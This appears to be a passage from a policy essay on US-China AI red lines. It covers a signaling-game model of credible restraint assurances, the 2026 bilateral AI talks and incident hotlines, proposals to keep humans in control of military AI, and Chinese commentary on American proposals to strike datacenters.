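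Even with a common line, each country would need an assurance that stopping would keep it safe. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* presents a model in which threats help a state get a better deal in many negotiations, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. AI could easily be such a case, because a country that fears a rival's future power may attack before the rival gains it.

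Patell and Guest study this problem with a series of signaling games. They want to know how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, and State B fears what A will do with it. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds.
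2. A chooses how large a signal of restraint, m, to send.
3. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
4. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

If A uses its advantage, B loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive A gains V_D, and a restrained A gains nothing. If A does not use its advantage, both sides get zero, not counting the cost of the signal. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when A incurs that cost.

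| Signal | When A pays m | Can it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public promise | Only if A breaks its promise | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever happens later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit | Immediately, but A gets it back by keeping its promise | Yes, if m is at least V_D |

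The main result is that A can reassure B only with a penalty that depends on A's behavior and is at least as large as what an aggressive A would gain by breaking its word. B generally still does not know whether A is aggressive or restrained, but it can safely wait because neither type would break the promise. Spending money to look peaceful does not work, because an aggressive A gains even more than a restrained one from being left alone and would spend the same amount.

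Breaking a public promise would probably not carry a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments might not be able to punish a country that AI had made far more powerful than they were.

Leaders can also change. Patell and Guest find that B attacks if it thinks the probability p that a restrained A will turn aggressive is greater than c / V_B, where c is B's loss from war and V_B is its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 20 and 100, B attacks when it puts the probability above 20 percent. This result holds only if the penalty is too small to restrain the new leaders, since a penalty above V_D would restrain an aggressive government too.

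A red line reverses the roles in this game. The state threatening to attack now makes the promise, and the rival decides whether to stop its own AI project. A similar condition should apply, so the rival can rely on a promise not to attack if the threatening state would lose more than it gained by attacking after the rival stopped. That gain is probably much smaller than the gain from lasting dominance, because a rival that has stopped is less dangerous but can still retaliate. The promise may therefore be easier to believe than the one Patell and Guest examine.

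If China stopped while American companies continued, it would have to trust American promises not to sabotage its remaining projects and not to use superintelligence against it later. A line that applied to both countries would make the second promise less necessary.

Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make American promises harder to break. The president normally has to tell Congress's intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but exceptions allow the president to limit the notice to eight members or delay it. Narrowing these exceptions would make it harder to sabotage a compliant rival in secret. It would also mean more people could leak a secret operation against a rival that had crossed the line.

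A more speculative proposal is for the United States to keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If Washington broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept this now. They are more hopeful about modest measures, because a rival that doubts whether AI could bring decisive power, or whether Washington would abuse it, needs less reassurance.

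### What the two governments discussed in 2026

The US–China talks of 2026 dealt mainly with accidents and military uses of AI. No publicly known agreement by either government specifies which AI developments would bring an attack, or rules out attacking a country that avoids them.

In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, but the American side kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two countries held their first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi's Washington summit then ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

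The two governments used different words for the incident channel they did announce. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's statement as covering "SI incidents" and the Chinese statement as covering "AI incidents". The difference may not matter for a hotline, but it would matter for a red line set at superintelligence.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, considers these arrangements confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. She writes that they are not arms control and have no enforcement or verification. They could still help Beijing ask whether a cyberattack on a datacenter was the start of something larger.

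Covert sabotage would make such a channel less useful, because it works only if each government believes the other when it says an incident was an accident. A government that had secretly sabotaged a rival's project would have to admit it, refuse to answer, or lie. If the rival caught it lying, the rival would have reason to doubt its next denial, even a true one.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals published shortly before the summit by two experts from a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear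 command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

Jiang's red lines are limits that the two countries would agree to place on their own armed forces, not actions that would trigger an attack. His request for a shared definition also matters for attack triggers, because a red line drawn at research "without people" would raise the same question of how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

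A hotline also works only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says Chinese officials wait for their leaders to agree on a response, which can take days. That would be too slow if an automated cyberattack required a decision within minutes. The delay would matter less for explaining a red line in advance, which diplomats could do over months.

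Washington may have more organizing to do than Beijing to communicate about red lines. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons, while AsiaOne reports that the United States splits national security policy on AI among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. A Chinese warning could reach one of these offices but not the others, much as most American officials never learned of Nixon's understanding with Golda Meir.

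The November meeting in Shenzhen produced the reported understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, whereas the red lines in MAIM mostly concern how companies build it, and a laboratory could automate all its research without military involvement.

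### How Chinese commentators heard the threat

While officials discussed hotlines, Chinese readers were learning about American proposals for strikes. Hu Xijin had treated the CNAS report as a reason to threaten retaliation. The news site Guancha (观察者网) was more diplomatic in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the idea "extremely reckless". Guancha acknowledges that a think tank's report is not American policy but says that openly discussing strikes on Chinese datacenters makes the atmosphere more hostile. It describes the datacenters as civilian infrastructure and argues that technological competition is no reason to go to war.

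In one article, Guancha calls AGI an unrealized technological idea that Americans are using to justify an attack. One article cannot show what Chinese leaders think, but if Chinese officials share this view, they may not recognize a private American warning as an attempt to prevent a shared danger.

The article also does not mention MAIM, under which China could sabotage American projects as well. Its readers learned only that an American expert had discussed bombing China. An American diplomat proposing a line for both countries would first have to explain that it would also apply to American datacenters.
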